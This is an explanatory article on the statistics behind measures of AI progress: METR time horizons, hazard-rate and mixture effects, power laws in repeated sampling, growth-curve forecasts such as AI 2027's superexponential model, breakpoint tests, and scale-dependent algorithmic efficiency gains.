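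Estimates of the same stated quantity therefore range from about an eighth of METR's figure to twice that figure. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the spread reflects real differences in difficulty and how much reflects bad timings. Nguyen and Fithian's 80% score is one way to compare the answers, because it requires only the estimated horizons and results on held-out tasks. The growth trend is less sensitive to the definition. Moss's random-task horizons are shorter throughout, which moves the projected date for a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030 if growth is exponential.

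### Where an AI system's curve crosses the human curve

People also fail more often on longer tasks. On METR's tasks, the fitted success rate for the professionals it hired falls to 50% at 98 minutes and to 22% at 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues that a fixed 50% target is a poor test of human-level ability, since people may not meet it on long tasks either. It proposes defining the horizon as the task length up to which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human participants. For GPT-5, this horizon was about 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours under the 50% target.

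By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The two fitted curves cross where

log₂ H = (a − a_h) / (b − b_h).

An AI system's 50% horizon in minutes, h, is given by log₂ h = a/b, where a is its log-odds of success on a one-minute task and b is the amount those log-odds fall with each doubling of task length. The crossing point in minutes, H, is the task length at which the system and people are equally likely to succeed. It is given by log₂ H = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h), where a_h and b_h are the same quantities for people. The same gain in a increases H by a larger factor than h because the divisor is smaller. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, b is 0.58 and b_h is 0.38, so the divisor is 0.20 instead of 0.58. This alone would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to about 2.3 months. Most of the apparent speed-up can therefore come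 from using the crossing point instead of the 50% horizon, even if the AI systems improve no faster.

The crossing point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 440 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Claude's slope was 0.40, almost the same as the human slope, and calculating the crossing point meant dividing by the difference, about 0.02. Two shallow, nearly parallel curves stay close together over a huge range of task lengths, so a small change in either slope moves their crossing point enormously.

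The table keeps Claude's 50% horizon at its published 4 hours and 49 minutes and changes only the slope.

| Claude's loss in log-odds per doubling | Predicted success on a 16-hour task | Task length at which the curves cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 34% | They never cross |
| 0.40 | 33% | About 460,000 years |
| 0.42 | 33% | 16 years |
| 0.45 | 31% | 71 days |
| 0.50 | 30% | 6 days |

The second row differs from the published estimate only because it uses rounded values. A test with a few dozen long tasks could not distinguish a 31% success rate from a 33% one, yet the crossing point moves from 71 days to hundreds of thousands of years. This measure depends on differences between slopes, and Barry had found that estimating separate slopes for AI systems added more noise than information. METR also published these slopes before it removed the penalty that had flattened its curves. Both curves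 are extrapolated from tasks of at most 30 hours, and at 444 billion minutes each predicts about one success in 200,000 attempts.

The human curve is uncertain too, because METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude's crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

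The author warns readers not to take the 444 billion figure literally, but defends the measure. The author argues that an infinite horizon makes sense under this definition because it means only that the AI system is more reliable than the human participants at every task length, and that a comparison with imperfect human data is more informative than a fixed target with no known connection to human performance. The projected date for overtaking people at every task length changes less than the horizons do, moving from September 2026 with METR's human data to December 2026 with the stronger human performance. That projection assumes a growth curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

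The success rates support the more modest part of this defense. On a 16-hour task, the fitted curves put the chance of success at about 33% for Claude and 22% for METR's participants, and Claude's figure barely changes across the slopes in the table. An analyst can argue from these rates, without calculating where the curves cross, that Claude had caught up with these participants on METR's tasks.

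## Why averages over unlike tasks can mimic a law of failure

METR's curves show that AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, but not how the chance of failure changes during a task. An AI system that works alone for hours might be as likely to fail in the last hour as in the first. Its errors might also accumulate and make failure more likely, or it might become more reliable as it works. Several researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by using the shape of the curves to infer the hazard, which is the rate of failure at a given point in a task among attempts that have not yet failed.

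### A half-life for AI systems

The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, a hazard that never changes. He measured it per minute of human working time, not per minute that the AI system runs. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the hazard. The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why a system that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

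If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His exponential curves also seemed to fit the success rates about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that AI systems recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He called the results suggestive and asked for a formal test.

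METR's human participants did not fit a constant hazard. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, which makes 12 hours eight half-lives. A constant hazard therefore predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also gave another explanation, that the human curve pools people of different ability, and combining different constant hazards produces what looks like a declining hazard. In a footnote, he warned that the same could happen with AI systems if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

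### A hazard that seems to decline

Gus Hamilton supplied a more formal test in January 2026, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted it the next month as evidence against his own hypothesis. Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's results. A Weibull curve has the form

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k, the shape parameter, sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

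Every AI system had a k below 1. The values clustered around 0.6, so the hazard falls by about 24% with each doubling of time. For people, k was about 0.37.

These differences matter most far from the 50% horizon. Suppose three workers all have a 50% horizon of one hour, but their values of k are 1, 0.6 and 0.37. On a four-hour task, they succeed 6%, 20% and 31% of the time, respectively. On a five-minute task the order reverses, and they succeed 94%, 86% and 76% of the time. A lower k therefore makes high reliability look further away. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by nearly four years with a k of 1 (a constant hazard) and by about six years with a k of 0.6.

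METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two curves give 99% horizons that differ 20-fold, and Ord concluded that such horizons are deeply uncertain. He was more confident about the declining hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every system. But all the systems attempted largely the same tasks, so anything about those tasks that lowers k would lower it for every system. The agreement between systems is therefore much weaker evidence of a declining hazard than it looks.

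### Two kinds of task

Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour, regardless of task length. The table shows how an AI system would perform.

| Task length | Success on low-hazard tasks | Success on high-hazard tasks | Average success | Share of successes that are on low-hazard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 71% |
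| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 97% |

An analyst who sees only the averages can calculate an apparent hazard from them. In the first hour, it is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. Between hours 2 and 4, it is ln(0.477/0.344)/2, or about 0.16 (using averages to three decimals). The apparent hazard has fallen by almost two thirds, though no task's hazard has changed. The high-hazard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the successes at longer lengths come almost entirely from the low-hazard tasks, and the apparent hazard moves toward their rate of 0.1.

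A Weibull curve drawn through the averages at one and four hours has a k of 0.62, very close to the value Hamilton found for AI systems. At two hours, the curve predicts 50% success, while the average is 48%, a difference too small to detect in METR's data.

Someone using such a system would care whether the decline is real. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of finishing a one-hour stretch of work. If k is 0.6 within each task, it has a 60% chance of finishing four hours of work without a restart. Splitting the work into four fresh starts would lower the chance to 41%, assuming each start resets the hazard. Under a constant hazard, the chance is 41% whether or not the work is split.

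### What a single curve leaves open

The example uses two invented hazards, but Zhao proved in November 2026 that METR's own curve has the same problem. The simplest case is the logistic curve with a slope β of 1. Let the hazard λ vary between tasks with density h × e^(−hλ), so that low hazards are more common than high ones and the average is 1/h. Average success on tasks of length t is then

∫ h e^(−hλ) e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

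with the integral running over all hazards from zero up. This is exactly METR's curve with a 50% horizon of h, yet every task in it has a constant hazard. Flatter curves need a wider spread of hazards, but the construction works for any β up to 1.

The same curve can also come from hazards that rise. Zhao gave each task a Weibull hazard with a common shape k and a multiplier Z of its own, which survival analysts call its frailty:

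p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where p is the AI system's chance of success on that task. If the spread of Z is the same at every task length, some spread will reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever k is at least β, and none will if k is smaller. So the curve sets only a lower limit on k. Claude Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6, which is compatible with falling, constant and rising hazards alike. Since a β of 1 or less means an 80% horizon no longer than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a reader can often check this from the two published figures.

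A Weibull fit has the same limitation. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the average, k came out at 0.53. The curve across tasks does not identify the hazard within a task, and measuring more tasks would not help, because the competing explanations predict identical averages. Demographers have known about this effect since at least the 1970s. The frailest members of a population die first, so the survivors appear to age more slowly than they do.

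### What agreement between repeated runs adds

METR's repeated runs of the same tasks contain information that the average leaves out. In the example with two kinds of task, the system succeeds on 63.6% of one-hour tasks. If every one-hour task had that chance of success, two independent runs of the same task would both succeed 40% of the time (0.636²). With the mixture, both runs succeed 48% of the time, because the successes are concentrated on the low-hazard tasks. With enough pairs of runs, an analyst could tell whether the tasks were a mixture or all had the same chance of success.

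The figure of 48% is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, which is no coincidence. Under a constant hazard, getting through an hour twice is as hard as getting through two hours once. In Zhao's statistical model, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k),

which is the chance that one run would succeed if the task were 2^(1/k) times longer. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average, however much the tasks differ. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve moved sideways by 1/k doublings of task length. A distance of exactly one doubling means a constant hazard. A longer distance means a falling hazard, and a shorter one means a rising hazard.

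Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task, every run had the same outcome. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and every task of a given length were equally hard for a given AI system. METR's suite therefore has the large differences between tasks that can produce a false decline. Matching outcomes also move the curve for two successes closer to the single-run curve, which lowers the estimate of 1/k. If an AI system always or never solved each task, the two curves would be identical.

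Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who used the same runs and found that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was, on average, about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single success. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and a k of 0.6 would make it about ten times shorter.

### METR's two releases

Zhao estimated 1/k for each AI system in METR's original release of 170 tasks and in the enlarged release of 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second set of estimates is not an independent test of the first.

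Neither release gave evidence of a declining hazard. Zhao repeated the analysis with different tasks, weights and pairs of runs, producing more than 600 estimates across the AI systems. None of the estimates that Zhao counted as formal evidence had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. Many of the 600 use the same runs, so they aren't separate tests. The results also don't rule out a decline.

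Many of the strongest systems, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, had intervals entirely below 1. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence that the hazard rises. The table shows how many systems had such intervals, out of those for which an estimate was possible.

| Runs and tasks used | Original release | Enlarged release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
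| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

Comparing runs from different batches guards against shared faults. If a server problem makes several runs fail together, their outcomes agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard seems to rise. Runs that METR launched at different times are less likely to share such a fault. With only pairs of such runs, the estimates of 1/k in the original release ranged from 0.24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5, which correspond to k between about 2 and 4.

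The evidence for a rising hazard is less clear in the enlarged release. It disappears when the analyst uses only the tasks on which METR timed people, or only those with estimated times. Smaller samples give wider intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the AI systems with enough data, the median 1/k was 0.66 for the full set of tasks, 0.78 for the timed ones and 0.98 for the estimated ones. Zhao names errors in the human times and the mix of tasks as possible causes but could not establish either.

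A further check used three runs instead of two. If Zhao's statistical model is right, the probability that all three succeed gives a second estimate of k that should match the first. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI systems in the enlarged release and 3 of 31 in the original, more often than chance would produce. The model therefore doesn't describe every system well, but only one of these eight was among the strongest systems, so the check does little to weaken the main result.

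### Assumptions that the runs cannot test

All these estimates assume that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. Zhao compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear sign that same-batch pairs agreed more. But the comparison was weak. In simulations it usually failed to detect a modest correlation, and for the strongest systems in the original release, its interval was too wide to exclude a correlation large enough to explain the result. Using pairs from different batches avoids correlation within a batch, but not a fault that persists across batches.

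The method also assumes that difficulty is spread the same way among short tasks as among long ones. This may be false, since METR's longest tasks come from different sources than its shortest, and the resulting error could go in either direction. The choice of which tasks to rerun can also distort the estimate. In one of Zhao's calculations, a true 1/k of 1 came out as 1.14 because harder and longer tasks were more likely to enter the analysis. It is impossible to tell from outcomes alone whether something like this happened.

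Errors in the human times are less of a threat to the finding of a rising hazard. If recorded times scatter around the true ones, the scatter raises the estimate of 1/k, so the correct value would be even lower. The direction of the result also doesn't depend on the Weibull form. A more general version of Zhao's argument holds for almost any hazard shape, as long as the tasks differ only by a multiplier and the average success rates follow a logistic curve.

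The most important assumption is that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. An analyst must assume this to read k as a change of hazard within a task. But METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, and the long ones may be harder from the first minute. A k of 2 could mean that an AI system's errors compound as it works, but it could equally mean that the difficulty of a whole task grows faster than the time a person needs for it. METR's data fit both explanations, and more runs of the same tasks would not show which is right.

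A Weibull or logistic curve can still describe average success on METR's mix of tasks, and that average is what a user needs when picking a task at random from the suite. But the curve doesn't show that AI systems become less likely to fail as they work through a task, or that people are better than AI systems at recovering from errors. Ord's first inference has the same weakness, because a roughly exponential curve doesn't show that tasks are chains of steps with no recovery from errors.

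### A power law from exponential gains

The same averaging produces a well-known pattern in repeated sampling, where an AI system attempts a problem many times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. Here, researchers had enough attempts at each problem to examine the problems separately.

In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from language models to each of a set of mathematics problems. They found that the average success rate S followed

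−ln S = a × n^(−b),

where n is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. When S is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this should be surprising. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law. If p is 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. The researchers checked 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH and found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each one, while the average over the same problems followed a power law.

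The explanation lies in how p varies between problems. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that n attempts all fail is

∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

The unsolved share is then 1/11 after ten attempts, 1/101 after 100 and 1/1,001 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cuts it about tenfold, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

Other exponents come from other spreads. For large n, only problems with a very small p remain unsolved, and for those (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1). Substituting u = pn gives

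∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−pn) dp ≈ C × n^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du.

The last integral does not depend on n, so the unsolved share falls as n^(−b). With n attempts, most problems with a p well above 1/n are solved, and few of those with a p well below it are. The average therefore depends mostly on how many problems have a p below 1/n. *More Bang for the Buck*, a January 2026 paper, derives the same formula in a similar way. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions the average follows a power law only if the density of problems near zero has this form.

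This repeats the hazard calculation, with attempts in place of time and p in place of the hazard. METR's logistic curve has a power-law tail, since it is close to (h/t)^β for very long tasks.

On the 128 problems, the fitted exponent b rose from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia language model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.37 for the largest, with 12 billion. According to the fitted formula, the largest model solves 1.6% of the problems with one attempt, 47% with 100 and 87% with 10,000. Fitting a distribution to the success rates on single attempts gave a second estimate of b that didn't use the power law. The two estimates agreed closely, which is good evidence for the explanation. On artificial data with a known exponent, the estimate from the distribution had about a tenth of the relative error of the estimate from the power law.

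The power law correctly describes the average over the range that the researchers measured. It doesn't describe how repeated attempts help on any one problem, and it may not hold for another set of problems. If every problem had a p of at least 5%, at most 0.6% would remain unsolved after 100 attempts, and the share would keep falling exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states that, in general, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law when there are too few nearly impossible problems. Even on the 128 problems, the power law can't continue forever. Once only the hardest solvable problem is left, the curve must fall exponentially, or flatten if other problems have a p of zero.

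Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help create the pattern by choosing problems that vary widely in difficulty. They add that researchers may be more likely to notice and report a clean power law than an irregular curve.

### The same task at several lengths

Brown's data were enough to settle the question for repeated sampling because they included results for each problem as n grew. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths. An experiment that did could distinguish a changing hazard from a mixture of tasks. Researchers could take an eight-hour project, define what an AI system should have achieved after one, two and four hours of human working time, and run the system many times up to each point. The table shows the expected results on a single task if the system gets through the first hour 80% of the time.

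| Length of the same task | Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Rising hazard, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 64% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 41% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 46% | 17% | Practically none |

Fifty runs at each length would be enough to tell these columns apart. Differences between tasks could not produce the pattern, because there is only one task. Researchers would still need to repeat the experiment on many projects, since the hazard might rise in some and fall in others. They should compare the results task by task before averaging them.

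Sinha and colleagues have done something close to this with their running-total task, in which every step is equally hard by design. Accuracy per step fell for language models that answered without reasoning first, so their hazard rose. This is more direct evidence than any time-horizon curve can give, but it comes from a task with one correct plan and no way to undo a mistake in the score. The researchers also warn that real projects have other sources of error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes HORIZON, a benchmark that moves toward more realistic work, with families of tasks in several domains that require more and more steps.

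Runs of a single task can also differ. If an AI system chooses a good plan in half its runs and a bad one in the rest, the bad runs will fail early and the hazard will seem to fall, just as it does with two kinds of task. Zhao therefore suggests planting errors partway through, as Sinha and colleagues did. Researchers could start many runs from the same saved point, half with a planted error and half without, and measure directly whether the system recovers or makes more mistakes.

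## How the assumed shape of growth sets a forecast

A time horizon describes a single AI system. To measure how fast AI is progressing, an analyst fits a second curve to the time horizons of many systems, plotted by release date. The second curve has far fewer data points than the first. METR's enlarged release has 228 tasks but only 14 AI systems, 11 of which set a record when they came out. Forecasters then extend the curve years beyond the last point, where the forecast depends mostly on the formula they assumed, as it did for the three values 1, 2 and 4.

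### Four shapes for one set of horizons

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted an item-response model in which the ability of AI systems follows a chosen curve over time. If ability rises in a straight line, time horizons grow exponentially. Moss compared the straight line with two curves that can accelerate, a quadratic and a power law, and with one that levels off. The table gives the average forecast dates for 50% horizons of one month of working time and of 125 years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, associates the 125-year horizon with automated coding.

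| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years | 95% range for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Going from one month to 125 years takes between ten and eleven doublings. The straight line covers them in 46 months and the quadratic in 25, so the gap between the two forecasts grows from ten months to 31. Moss adds that all the ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

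The four curves fitted about equally well. When Moss compared them by cross-validation, their total log-probabilities differed by at most about six points. This test probably has little power to separate growth shapes, because when one result is left out, an analyst can still estimate the system's ability from its other results, whatever the trend over time. A harder test might favour one of the shapes.

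A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. Adding the older systems introduced a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which no single smooth curve fitted well.

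METR also defends the exponential on its website. For systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line through the horizons themselves or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is good evidence against the line and the hyperbola, but Moss's quadratic and power law are much closer to an exponential than those two shapes are.

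METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. Suppose a horizon starts at one hour and would double every four months if nothing limited it. After a year it would be 8 hours with no ceiling, 7.99 hours with a ceiling of 10,000 hours, and 7.5 hours with a ceiling of 100 hours. METR's intervals for a single horizon often span a factor of two in each direction, so differences this small would not show up in the data. This is a sound reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is not evidence that none exists.

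### The curve behind AI 2027

The most public dispute about growth shapes concerned *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying simulation forecast when a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply, would arrive. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, criticized the simulation in detail.

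One of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes until it reached a threshold. One forecaster set the threshold at 1.5 months of work and another at ten years. Each gave a probability of roughly 40% to exponential growth and about the same to a "superexponential" curve. On that curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If T is the first doubling time and α the reduction, n doublings take

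T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α.

This never exceeds T/α, which is 45 months here, however large n becomes. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting point. The table shows the consequences in months, without the simulation's later adjustment for AI systems speeding up research.

| Start and threshold | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
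|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 234 | 45 |

The measured starting horizon had little influence on the superexponential dates. Making it 60 billion times shorter delays the superexponential forecast by only eight months, compared with more than 13 years for the exponential one. According to titotal, a Reddit user had tried this in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, with a median of 2035.

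The original simulation fixed the reduction at 10%, although the forecast depends heavily on it. Reaching the ten-year threshold takes 37 months with a 10% reduction, 51 months with 5%, and 28 months with 15%.

The forecasters argued that each doubling should get easier, because going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. They also cited METR's finding of faster growth in 2024 and 2025. But according to the critique, AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from, and a recent speed-up fits many curves, including a permanent shift to a faster exponential. The forecasters also argued that companies now release language models sooner after training. That would, however, make progress between releases look faster than it was, and one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, agreed to drop the argument.

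The authors acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that publishing a flawed forecast lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. Lifland agreed that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the result. His June 2025 revision treated the size of the reduction as uncertain. The authors at first expected the critique to leave their median date roughly unchanged, but later added that the resulting changes might move it significantly.

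*The practical value of flawed models* had already put the probability of the superexponential curve at about zero in its run of the simulation. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to how closely a forecast must match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes asked for too close a match. Titotal's case against the curve itself is strong, though, because the infinite horizon after T/α comes from the formula and not from any measurement. When Moss fitted later data with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the estimate of that date barely moved from what Moss had assumed beforehand. Growth may still be faster than exponential, but METR's data can't show when a curve like Moss's would reach infinity.

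### Where the trend begins

An analyst who assumes exponential growth still has to choose the first system to include. The table gives METR's doubling times for three starting dates. The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, and extends each trend measured on the enlarged set of tasks.

| Trend starts in | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks | Growth per year, enlarged tasks | One-month horizon |
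|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

METR did not rerun the three oldest systems, so the first row uses their original horizons in both columns. Moss's straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1, which agrees with METR's 131 days. The older estimate of seven months and the newer one of about four come from applying the same method to different periods.

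The starting date matters more here than the change of tasks. A forecast based on the trend since 2024 also assumes that whatever sped up growth that year will continue. titotal points out that Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip, had many stretches of unusually fast or slow growth. METR suggested in its 2025 study that training AI systems to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. But if growth has permanently sped up, including the slow years before 2023 makes the estimate too low.

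### Testing for a break

Instead of picking a starting date by eye, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and compare them with a single line. The broken line always fits at least as well, because it has more constants to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for them:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n,

where n is the number of points, S the sum of squared errors and k the number of fitted constants. The lower value wins. A breakpoint adds two constants, its date and the change of slope, so with 14 points it must cut the squared errors by at least 31%.

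This penalty can be too small when the program has searched through many dates. If it tested ten independent dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would find at least one false break about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still above 5%.

Breaks near the end of the data are the easiest to get wrong. Suppose three systems come out six months apart, the true doubling time is six months, and each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of 1.5. The slope fitted through three evenly spaced points depends only on the first and last, and a typical error in that slope would give an estimated doubling time of either 4.2 or 10 months.

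Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which each curve has to predict later systems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earliest systems in each data set. It measured their errors over the following six months, then added one more system and repeated the process. It had chosen the six-month error in advance as its main measure. It also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

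Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures: METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two separate lines described the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other language models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

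This is stronger evidence for acceleration than the close scores in Moss's comparison are against it, because predicting later systems is closer to what a forecaster does. But it doesn't identify the shape of the growth, since several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. Epoch concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. Curves that give similar predictions over six months can also differ by years on when systems will reach a 125-year horizon.

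### Rates of progress on an index

Epoch AI has published two figures for the acceleration of its index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace of progress increased by 90% in April 2024. A later update reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, 2.3 times the rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The first article also estimates that progress on METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

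The ratio depends heavily on which period counts as "before". The next table uses Epoch's scores for the first and last language model in each period. This is cruder than fitting a line, but it shows the effect. From April 2024 to November 2025, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year.

| Earlier period begins with | Points a year until April 2024 | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
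| Gopher, December 2021 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 12 |

GPT-4 was far ahead of its predecessors, and the record then barely moved for a year. A baseline that starts with GPT-4 includes that slow year but not the jump before it, so later progress looks extraordinarily fast. According to a comment under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, Epoch tests for a break in the trend using scores older than those on its public page, which guards against this.

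The same scores suggest that reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration. Non-reasoning models improved by only about 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the ten and a half months from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. The later rate is about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 for the best reasoning models, but their average of 6 points a year over the whole period hides this change. This interpretation is tentative because the individual scores are uncertain by several points.

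Any claim of acceleration also assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares this with temperature, where a rise from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 2 to 3. If going from 130 to 140 on an index is a smaller improvement than going from 140 to 150, a steady rise in points is an acceleration. The same problem applies to METR's horizons because exponential growth is a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, so "acceleration" in horizons usually means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

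### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Some forecasts separate progress into more computation and better algorithms. Analysts usually measure better algorithms by how much computation they save. If a new method reaches the old method's loss with a tenth of the computation, the gain is tenfold. By this measure, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The standard formula treats the gain as a single multiplier that applies at every scale and grows with time.

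Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from small language models one at a time. Most contributed less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements gave a factor of 7.9 over an LSTM, the network design common before 2017, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. The total at small scale was still below 100 after including published estimates for the improvements the researchers couldn't test.

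They found most of the missing efficiency in improvements that are worth more at larger scale. Suppose loss, after subtracting the part that no training can remove, falls as C^(−x) for an old method and as C^(−y) for a new one, where C is computation. Setting the two losses equal gives

gain = constant × C^(1 − x/y).

If y is larger than x, the gain grows with the budget. In the experiments, transformers, the design behind today's language models, went from a 7.9-fold advantage over LSTMs at a high loss to a 29-fold advantage at a lower one. When this trend is extended to 2023 budgets, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of splitting the budget accounts for another factor of 3.7. The total gain came to a factor of 3,360, and Ho's figure is still 6.5 times as large.

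A gain that depends on scale can look like progress over time. Compute budgets (C) for notable language models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain proportional to C^0.35 rises by a little over 60% a year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers because they are about twice as efficient at every size.

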